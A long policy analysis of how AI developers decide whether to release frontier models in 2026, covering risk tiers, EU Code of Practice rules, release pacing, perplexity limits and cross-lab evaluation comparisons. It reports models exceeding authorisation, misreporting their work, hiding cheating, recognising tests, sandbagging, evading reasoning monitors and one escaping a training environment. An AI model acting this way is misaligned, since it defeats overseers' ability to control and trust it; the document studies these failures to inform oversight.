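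"Internal use only" means that staff can work with the model under monitoring, while "withholding" means that nobody uses it except to test and repair it in a sealed environment. The bottom right cell requires withholding because, at the highest tier, a thief or a single dishonest employee could do too much damage.

The table leaves so much to judgement that a committee could get the result it wants by arguing about whether the safeguards "hold". The committee therefore needs to set numerical criteria in advance.

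### A separate test for bad tendencies

Misuse filters look for harmful requests, so they do little when a customer makes an innocent request and the model does something harmful to fulfil it. Vetting customers doesn't help much either, because a model can overstep just as easily for an honest customer as for a dishonest one.

The committee therefore needs a second test with its own limit. The test's inputs are how often the model seriously oversteps or deceives people, how many jobs it will do, and what share of those attempts monitoring would stop. In the earlier example of internal use, the limit was about 1 overstep in 180,000 jobs.

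Staged access reduces the number of incidents but doesn't change the rate per job. If a model seriously oversteps in 1 of 100,000 jobs, a public service that runs 5 million jobs a day will have 50 incidents a day, while a small group running 5,000 jobs a day will have one about every 20 days. Releasing the model to the small group may be a reasonable way to learn about the problem if the jobs are harmless and somebody is watching, but it would be reckless if the jobs gave the model control of a power station.

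Internal use is not automatically safer than release. A developer's own agents may have access to its code, its computers and the training of the next model, so they could do more damage than a customer's agent that can only edit a spreadsheet.

A model that fails this test should stay out of use until the developer has retrained it or limited what it can reach so tightly that overstepping would do little harm. For instance, the developer could remove its internet access and require a person to approve every action outside a sealed folder. The final decision is the stricter of the results from this test and the table.

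### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners first. The model succeeded on AISI's undefended test networks. This did not prove that it could break into a well-run company, but the results were far from ruling that out. The model therefore belongs at least in the middle row of the table.

For a model this capable, staged access was the right decision unless Anthropic had strong evidence that its safeguards would hold against the public. Restricting access also has a benefit missing from the table, because partners who maintain widely used software could use the same skill that helps attackers find flaws to start repairing them before most attackers had a comparable model. That advantage shrinks once a rival releases a similar model, and it doesn't help software whose maintainers aren't partners.

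Limiting access to partners did not protect against the model's bad tendencies. The model also suspected it was being tested without saying so, so its good behaviour in tests deserved less weight than usual.

### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its next model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. It then designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical before releasing it in September. A safety margin should lead a company to act when a model may have reached a threshold, as OpenAI did here. Irregular had seen no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and a less cautious company might have used that result to argue for a lower rating.

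OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in two forms. Only a small group of trusted testers received the strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The ordinary version went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days".

The two forms belong in different cells of the bottom row. For the full version, the table gives staged access with no planned widening, which matches what OpenAI did. For the ordinary version, it gives staged access followed by general release if the safeguards hold against the public. OpenAI followed the same order but left only a few days between the stages. That is very little time to learn from monitoring the first stage, and a patient attacker might still have been preparing when the general release began.

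The public evidence that the safeguards hold is also incomplete. According to OpenAI, the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and human red-teaming, while refusing fewer harmless ones. This is an improvement, but a comparison with an older model does not show how long a capable attacker would take to get past the safeguards, which a committee needs to know.

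The results on tendencies conflict. OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, of whether a model exceeds its authority when trying to complete a difficult or impossible task. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without additional safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in AISI's simulation, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed unrequested attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

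Greater hacking skill may explain part of AISI's result, but not why a model that never overstepped in one test did so in more than a quarter of runs in another. The developer knew about the Hugging Face incident when it trained the new model, so the model may have learned to avoid that kind of mistake without becoming more careful in general. It may also have recognised one test more easily than the other. A committee should give more weight to the worse result, because a good score on one test does not refute evidence of a serious failure on another.

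OpenAI tested for these tendencies at length. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on alignment (whether the model's behaviour matches what people intend) and on how easily people can monitor the model, including evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research. OpenAI applies its thresholds in a separate chapter on preparedness. The alignment and monitoring chapters describe how the model behaved but not what result would have stopped the release.

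In a passage of the system card quoted by the newsletter Transformer, OpenAI admits that it would probably fail to catch the model if it tried to underperform covertly. OpenAI considers the model's alignment its main protection and treats monitoring of the model's reasoning as an extra layer. The alignment tests are therefore especially important, but covert underperformance could spoil them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

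OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, altogether. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). It fell short in staying within its scope and authorisation, and in how it reported its work to users.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives more detail from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. The model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and did not accurately report what it had and had not done. Mint calls this last fault deceptive, but the published statements do not establish whether the model meant to mislead anyone. An escape from a training environment on 20 September involved a different model.

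Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. If an agent needs a file in a locked folder, a lazy agent stops and reports the problem, even if it could have found a permitted copy elsewhere, while a persistent one keeps looking and may use somebody else's password. Training that rewards finished work can encourage this kind of persistence, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

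Better misuse filters would not have fixed any of this, because the users had asked for legitimate work. The separate test also supports OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. The case also shows that a model can fail without crossing a new capability threshold. OpenAI tracks capabilities in three areas, and it stopped this release for a reason outside them.

The decision applied only to the larger model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new models with the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol on price and performance, which indicates that the smaller model went on sale.

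On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out the same day. Mowshowitz quotes its main findings, which compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra:

| Subject | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
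|---|---|
| Most alignment tests | Similar |
| Reports on its own work | More likely to omit obstacles it knew about |
| Recognising tests | More signs of it |
| Monitoring of its reasoning | Better at evading it in some tests |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Became worse in testing, after which OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses |
| Version with fewer cyber refusals | Only for a smaller, separately approved group at launch |
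| Monitoring and containment | Expanded monitoring for misaligned behaviour, stronger containment for internal training and tests |

These results do not show how much GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI withheld, because they compare it only with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles, which is worrying given that GPT-6.1 Astra failed partly because of how it reported its work. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much better than GPT-6.1 Astra in this respect, but outsiders cannot tell unless OpenAI publishes how often each model leaves out known obstacles.

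The clearest changes are in the protections around the model. Stronger containment can justify a release if it catches enough of the model's mistakes, but that is harder to argue when the model is better at evading one kind of monitoring. Mowshowitz thinks monitors that observe both the model's reasoning and its actions can catch sabotage or escape attempts for now, but he doubts that monitoring reasoning will stay useful for long.

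GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model to reach High in AI self-improvement. This gave a committee more reason to demand a low rate of misreporting, since OpenAI warns in the system card that a model could give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. The public evidence does not show why this model met the standard and GPT-6.1 Astra did not. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the standard.

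### Whether a rival's risk justifies taking more

A developer may argue that its rivals will release dangerous models anyway, so withholding its own would do it great harm and protect nobody. This is the argument from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists.

Anthropic moved towards this argument in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy still allows it to slow down, and Anthropic did delay training its latest model in November.

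The case for counting only marginal risk is strongest for misuse, because an attacker needs only one model. If a rival's model already gives a criminal group a 4 per cent chance of success, and adding a second model raises it to 4.5 per cent, then withholding the second prevents only half a percentage point of risk, while its developer loses customers, income and perhaps influence over how the industry behaves. If careful companies drop out, the least careful ones will build the most advanced models. CBS News reports that opponents of a slowdown make a similar argument about countries, warning that restrictions in the United States could let China get ahead.

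One provision of the Code reflects this reasoning. A developer does not have to follow the Code's rules on protecting a model from theft if a more capable model's weights are already available for download. A thief would gain little, and nobody can recall the public copies.

The marginal-risk argument is weaker when the rival sells a hosted service, because the rival could soon fix its safeguards. The rival's model could also be good at hacking but poor at biology. FAR.AI, for example, cheaply found general bypasses of Grok 4.5's safeguards, but none in biology. At most, that result would support a marginal-risk argument about the fields in which Grok's safeguards failed.

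A more serious objection is that the standard can keep falling. Suppose each new release carries 10 per cent more risk than the riskiest model already available. Every developer can truthfully call its own addition small, but after eight releases the risk has more than doubled. Each company also has an incentive to overestimate how dangerous its rivals' models are, and it rarely has access to their private tests.

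The argument that a rival has already released an equally dangerous model also fails for loss of control. A criminal can use either of two models with the same hacking skills, so the second adds little risk. But a second model that might escape its developer adds another chance of escape. If each has a 1 per cent chance of escaping, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 per cent.

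The AI Office told the Code's signatories at a meeting on 17 July 2026 that it would allow marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure, according to the German site Digital Magazin. Digital Magazin takes this to mean that a developer cannot simply point to a competitor, but must document which rival model it is using for comparison and which checks it will still carry out. The AI Office had not yet settled on a method for judging whether a rival's model is less safe.

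That position seems about right for misuse. A developer should have to show that a model at least as capable in the same harmful field is already available to the same attackers, and will remain so. The developer should also announce when it relies on this argument, so that other developers and regulators can challenge it. Competitive pressure alone should not count, because it is always present.

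### Who can check or overrule the decision

Outside reviewers can check a developer's reasoning but usually cannot stop a release. METR could publish its criticism of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and readers could hold Anthropic to account for it, but METR had no power to change Anthropic's decision.

The Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable public version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as no riskier than one already assessed are exempt. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow their disclosure rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. Developers must also state in the Model Report whether and how outside evaluators influenced the release decision, but they may reject the evaluators'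 advice.

Evaluators embedded in a company, as a METR team now is at Anthropic, can watch how a release decision is made, ask for a test before the release date is fixed, and notice results that never reach the final report. But they may come to share the views of the developer's staff after working alongside them every day, or hesitate to publish something that would end the arrangement. The contract should therefore protect their right to publish, and ideally somebody other than the developer should pay them.

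A signatory must send the AI Office its Model Report before putting a model on the market, but does not have to wait for approval. Under the enforcement powers that took effect in August 2026, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that does not comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

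These powers work best against a hosted model, since no order can bring back published weights. They also tend to be used late, because an investigation takes time and a model may reach millions of users within days. The documents a developer writes before release therefore matter even if no official reads them in time to intervene. If the Model Report lists the conditions under which its justification fails, the AI Office can act when one of them occurs, without first proving that the original decision was wrong.

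## Setting the pace of releases from test findings

A release decision covers one model, and the next model may follow within weeks. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A developer that releases models this fast needs a rule for when to test again and how long to delay the next model.

### Calendar, trigger and findings rules

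A calendar rule requires tests at fixed intervals, such as every six months. It is easy to plan for, but models do not improve on a schedule. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that models can handle would grow about 2.4-fold in six months. A model could be safely below a threshold at one test and well past it before the next.

A trigger rule requires tests after a set gain in training compute or capability, or when the model gets new tools or new users. It works only for changes the developer measures. A trigger based on compute, for instance, would miss gains from a better training method.

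Small updates can also add up to a large change without triggering a test. Suppose a developer tests again whenever a version scores 20 per cent higher than the one before, and each update raises the score by 8 per cent. No update triggers a test, but after three of them the model scores 26 per cent higher than the version the developer last tested. The developer should therefore compare each version with the last one it fully tested.

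A findings rule blocks a release until the developer has fixed named faults and retested the model, which is roughly how OpenAI treated GPT-6.1 Astra. This ties the release date to the test results, but a developer that doesn't look hard for faults will have few to fix. It therefore makes sense to use triggers to start testing and findings to determine when it can end. A calendar rule is useful in case the triggers miss something.

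### The Code's schedule

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* combines all three. Throughout a model's life, signatories run lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points that they choose and justify. These points can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute, or the model's tools and permissions. Signatories may have to test more thoroughly or carry out a full assessment, depending on what these tests, monitoring and incident reports show.

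A developer must complete a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market, and again when changed conditions require an update to the Model Report. The developer doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, which makes frequent releases practical but also makes it possible to rely on old results for too long. For every reused result, a reviewer should ask how the model has changed since that test.

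Signatories must also review their whole safety framework every 12 months after a release, or sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works or they are not following it. Serious incidents and near misses involving similar models can justify an early review, so the Hugging Face break-in arguably gave other companies with comparable agents grounds for one. Early reviews probably matter more than the yearly deadline, since models can change a great deal in 12 months.

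The framework has to include an estimate of when the developer will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of its models has reached. If a developer expects to reach the next tier in four months, but the safeguards for that tier take six months to build, it can foresee a two-month delay unless it starts moving staff now.

### A six-week timetable

The Code doesn't set a minimum time between releases. This invented timetable shows what a fairly quick but serious round of testing might involve:

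| Week | Work | What the developer needs before going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Capability tests | The model's risk tier, including the safety margin |
| 3–4 | Outside red-teaming | A list of bypasses, with their severity and the hours each took to find |
| 5 | Fixes | A corrected version and a record of every change |
| 6 | Retesting | No serious bypass in a fresh search, and no new faults from the fixes |

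The first four weeks contain the 20 business days that the Code gives as an example, but the timetable is too short if each method needs that long.

Each failed retest adds a week of fixes and a week of retesting, so a release with one failed retest takes eight weeks. If each retest has a one in three chance of failing, the average is seven weeks, but one release in nine will take ten weeks or more. A developer that announces a date six weeks ahead will miss it a third of the time, or be tempted to pass a retest that should have failed. Announcing the date after the retest would be wiser.

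The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one capability index, and found that the lead on this index lasted a median of about seven weeks. Six weeks of testing would take up most of a typical lead, and one failed retest would use up the rest. This helps explain why companies are reluctant to extend testing.

Testing need not set a developer back as much as the comparison suggests. If every developer spends six weeks on testing, none falls behind. A developer can also run the capability tests and the red-teaming at the same time, which reduces the total to four weeks. The red-teamers would then start without knowing which of the model's abilities are most dangerous, though tests during training could give them a provisional list.

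Companies have sometimes accepted longer delays. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, more than twice the median lead. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the delay probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

### How findings change the timetable

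The severity of a finding should determine whether the developer stops the release, narrows access, or releases the model and patches it afterwards. A committee could agree on examples like these in advance:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A general bypass produces usable help with a nerve agent | Stop the release until a fix passes its retest |
| A bypass that took 30 hours to find produces usable help with shutting down a water company | Release only to vetted users until a fix passes its retest |
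| A bypass produces instructions for opening a simple lock, which are easy to find elsewhere | Release, and patch within days |

The last response works only for a hosted model.

The rate at which red-teamers find new bypasses indicates whether they have had enough time. Suppose one team works 200 hours a week and finds six new general bypasses in the first week, three in the second and one in the third. Another team, working the same hours on a different model, finds one, then three, then six. Both have found ten, but the first team is finding fewer each week, while the second is getting better at breaking the model and should continue. The rate has to be measured per hour of work, because more testers will usually find more bypasses.

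If testers work independently, the developer can also estimate the chance that the next discovery will be a new bypass. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of bypasses that testers have found exactly once by the total number of discoveries, including repeats. If testers have made 20 discoveries and found eight bypasses exactly once, the chance is about 8/20, or 40 per cent. If they have found only one bypass exactly once, it is about 5 per cent. A developer could decide beforehand to add a week of red-teaming whenever the estimate is above, say, 10 per cent.

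The developer has to test a fix with attacks that the engineers have not seen. Suppose red-teamers have found 40 working attacks, and the developer gives 20 to the engineers and withholds the other 20. The repaired filter blocks all 20 that the engineers worked with, but only 11 of the others. A retest using only the first 20 would have given a perfect score, even though 45 per cent of the withheld attacks still work. Once the engineers have studied those as well, the developer needs new attacks for the next retest, so a second failure may delay the release by more than the two weeks in the timetable.

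Strong safeguards also take longer to retest. If a retest should last three times as long as it took to find the original bypass, five full-time testers can check the fix for a 65-hour bypass in one week, but they would need more than two weeks for a 150-hour bypass.

### Anthropic's four delays

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced several delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies must slow down enough to develop AI safely. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had already called for slower capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

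Some news reports treated the delays as one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) begins by describing a six-week delay to the public release of the latest model, but the six weeks apply to pretraining, the initial stage of training, for the next model.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve |
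| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | While it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Use of each new model that advances the frontier in research on making later models more capable | 14 days after training |

The release pause is the clearest example of a rule that sets the pace of releases from test findings. Anthropic found that its classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. To judge when the pause should end, outsiders would need to know what standard the classifiers have to meet.

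The delay to internal deployment deals with a different danger, that the model might overstep while working for Anthropic's own staff.

The pretraining delay did not follow any incident, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic is using the time to move more than 100 staff to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens of technical staff it had already moved, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. The company has also set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal, and is improving its training data and environments.

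The six-week delay may do little to slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that the delay would push them back by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so it can start the January run with better methods. The security work alone could still make the delay worthwhile, since a model's weights are a target for theft as soon as they exist.

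### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

The 14-day wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build its successor. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, for models with significantly greater capabilities. A qualified government agency could extend that wait.

Under the six-week timetable, 14 days is enough only for the capability tests. Sixty days would allow the full timetable and one failed retest, and 90 days would allow three failed retests, so the longer period is much closer to what a serious assessment needs. A developer with only 14 days should probably start with tests of deception and overstepping, because a model used for internal research could do harm long before any customer tried to misuse it.

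Lifland also estimates how much the waits would delay two milestones, if developers kept to them throughout a period of rapid self-improvement:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The estimate for 60 to 90 days assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A rule limited to models with "significantly greater" capabilities would probably have less effect.

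Some critics think the voluntary wait is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, so six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. He compares the situation to driving through fog near a cliff, where the driver has to stop rather than slow down slightly. Lifland also wants a pause in AI research, followed by an attempt at an international agreement, but he sees some value in practising a waiting period while it is short.

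### Shared limits on development

A waiting period delays the use of a model that already exists. Amodei's essay also proposes limits on which models companies may train or deploy. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that an agency would set capability thresholds and could block models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety. The essay doesn't suggest values for these thresholds. The idea resembles a checkpoint system from his September essay. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes that system, under which a model that reached a threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before going further.

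OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a way to measure such a threshold a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that a model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score means better predictions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives OpenAI's scores on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that could solve long-standing mathematical problems about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as the formula does, these models gave the correct next token a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 37, 40 and 47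 per cent.

Pachocki expects further major new abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, and expects it to become harder to check whether models behave as intended. He proposes a common limit that developers would not cross until they reached a specific safety milestone, such as a replacement for monitoring a model's reasoning. He set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

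An advantage of perplexity is that a developer can measure it before the later training that turns a model into a product. It also reflects better training methods, which a limit on compute would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who for this reason considers perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute.

A common limit would need a common way of calculating the score. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, and the negative log probabilities add up to 104 for each. A model that splits the passage into 130 tokens scores 0.80 per token, while one that splits it into 160 scores 0.65. The second appears to have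 crossed a limit of 0.68, although it predicts the text no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, provided every company used the same text and kept it out of training.

Perplexity also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining, and developers could manipulate it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text poorly and so stay within the limit. They still support perplexity limits as part of a larger set of rules, and consider them harder to manipulate than a requirement to write an acceptable safety case. A perplexity limit seems most useful as a trigger for thorough testing, because the score alone doesn't show what a model can do or what the developer has to fix.

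### Whether outsiders can check a delay

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough to continue. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a pretraining delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real. The prospectus does not show whether Anthropic used the time well.

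Embedded evaluators could check more. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have employee-like access to Anthropic's models. But Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not fully kept their promise of such access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

To verify the 14-day wait, evaluators would need a log of every job that used the new model. They would also have to judge borderline cases, such as a project that improves a model's programming skills so it can write better monitoring software. Anthropic could call this safety work, but it would also make later models more capable. A public statement from the evaluators that they had checked the log would be much stronger evidence than Anthropic's own assurance.

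### Rivals and incumbents

Another objection is that Anthropic's rivals will keep releasing models while it waits. Amodei acknowledges that a six-week delay is substantial, because the top American companies are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese developers rarely exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

Amodei replies that responsible companies can set an example that helps them attract staff and customers, and so put pressure on others to follow. This has worked at least once, when OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. But example alone is unlikely to produce long delays, because the disadvantage of waiting grows with every week that rivals do not wait. Amodei accepts that self-regulation is not enough, and his proposed law would make all frontier companies in the United States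 follow the same rules.

A US law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions and wants to preserve that lead with chip export controls. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. His argument is a serious problem for a slowdown lasting years, but a six-week test or even a 90-day wait would fit within a six-month lead.

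The evidence on what investors think of delays is unclear. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons.

Other critics worry that the rules would protect established companies. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep others out. He also objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would have the power to stop a model. Amodei calls for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but this only partly answers the objection.

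Tech Trenches adds that an earlier draft bill from Anthropic was much weaker than the essay. The draft would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei now wants states to be free to go further than federal law. This gap between the draft and the essay is a good reason to judge the proposal by the text of a bill once there is one.

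Amodei responds to the worry about incumbents by saying that his law would cover only frontier companies, so most start-ups would be exempt. Tech Trenches answers that a company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs as the leaders with far less money. That objection is fair for mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. If they cost $30 million a year, a company with $300 million in revenue would spend 10 per cent of it on them, while one with $60 billion would spend 0.05 per cent. The waiting period is different because it applies to models with significantly greater capabilities. If that means greater than those of existing frontier models, the wait would mostly slow the leader and give challengers time to catch up. A government could reduce the remaining disadvantage by charging for mandatory tests in proportion to revenue.

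## Comparing results from different laboratories

A common limit on development works only if test scores are comparable across companies. A developer also needs comparable scores to show that its model adds little risk beyond that of a model a rival already sells. But two published scores can differ because the models differ, because the testers used different methods, or both.

### One model, several scores

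A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR's three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, and they differ only in how METR counted runs in which the model cheated.

Suppose a model makes 100 runs, of which 50 succeed honestly, 30 pass by cheating and 20 fail. Its success rate is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 71 per cent if testers exclude the 30 cheating runs (50 of 70), and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. Models probably cheat most on tasks they can't do honestly, so excluding those runs removes many of the hardest ones. The right rule depends on what the result is meant to show. Someone buying software should count a cheat as a failure, while someone estimating what a hacker could achieve should count it as a success if the same trick would work on a real target.

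The rule can also change how models rank. METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below it under one rule, at 11.3 hours, and apparently far above it under another, at 270 hours, although METR's tasks do not give reliable measurements at that length.

Reports of cheating likewise can't be used to rank models unless they give rates. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI tested five models on cyber tasks, that all five cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. This shows that cheating is common across models, but a model that cheats once in 200 runs and one that cheats in half of them would both count as having cheated.

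The harness can affect a score as much as the counting rule does. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the standard harness that ARC Prize, the test's publisher, uses to compare companies. On the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model retains.

The lower result is better for ranking models, and the higher one is better evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can do with good support. These aims conflict because a fair comparison requires the same harness for every model, while good elicitation requires fitting the harness to each one. If readers see only a rival's standard score next to OpenAI's 99.9 per cent, they are mostly comparing harnesses. Developers could report both scores and say how much time and money they spent on the fitted version.

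Even an undisputed result can make the gap between two models look large or small, depending on how it is described. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's models looked for 1,829 publicly known software flaws. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of them, and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3 per cent. Mythos therefore found 10 per cent more flaws than Opus, which can also be described as missing 44 per cent fewer.

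### Two system cards side by side

In November 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Each company had to judge whether its model could help create a new kind of biological weapon, and each decided that its model fell short of its upper threshold for biology. The table compares the expert tests that informed those decisions. The details for Mythos 5.2 come from passages of Anthropic's system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

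| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Open-ended prompts asking for new biological threats | Expert teams used the model in two research scenarios | No |
| Model version | Changed during outside testing | Shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5.2 | Only if both are the released version |
| Safeguards | Outside testers tried several settings | More permissive in biology than Fable 5.2 | Only at matching settings |
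| Attempts | Two pandemic experts | 16 people per scenario, with 16 hours | No |
| Grader | The same two experts | Graders who scored the teams' reports | No |
| Baseline | For the lower threshold, tools available in 2021 | Graders' estimate of the time needed without the model | No |
| Threshold | High reached, Critical not reached | CB-2 not reached | Roughly at the lower level, not at the upper one |

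The most comparable findings are qualitative. OpenAI's experts found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at combining known ideas into new ones. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. These could be the same weakness. If so, the two companies' separate findings are better evidence of it together than either is alone.

These numbers are much less useful for comparing companies than for comparing one company's models. No team using an Anthropic model has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but nobody scored GPT-6.2 Astra's ideas on that scale. Anthropic's graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2. Assuming eight-hour days, that would mean the model made the teams about 7.5 times as fast. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days, which suggests progress, although better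 teams could also have produced reports that were harder to reproduce.

Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. A control group would have tested this directly. People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them, as the software developers in METR's 2025 trial were.

OpenAI's card makes one part of the comparison easier by sorting its biology tests by whether they bear on the High or the Critical threshold, so a reader can see which evidence supports which decision. According to Mowshowitz, the new models did slightly worse than before on the tests for High and slightly better on those for Critical. He worries that a model might be deliberately underperforming, which would affect a comparison between companies if one company's models did so more than another's.

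The row for model versions is easy to overlook. SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on requests for help evading the safety checks on synthetic DNA orders. An early version, with OpenAI's separate biology filters off, rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Someone could therefore truthfully report either a very low or a perfect refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra".

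SecureBio had 15 working days of access in total before its final report was due, while the Code of Practice gives 20 as an example of enough time. It received the updated versions a week before the deadline. When a developer changes a model this late, an outside tester may have to compare a thoroughly tested early version of one company's model with a briefly tested final version of another's.

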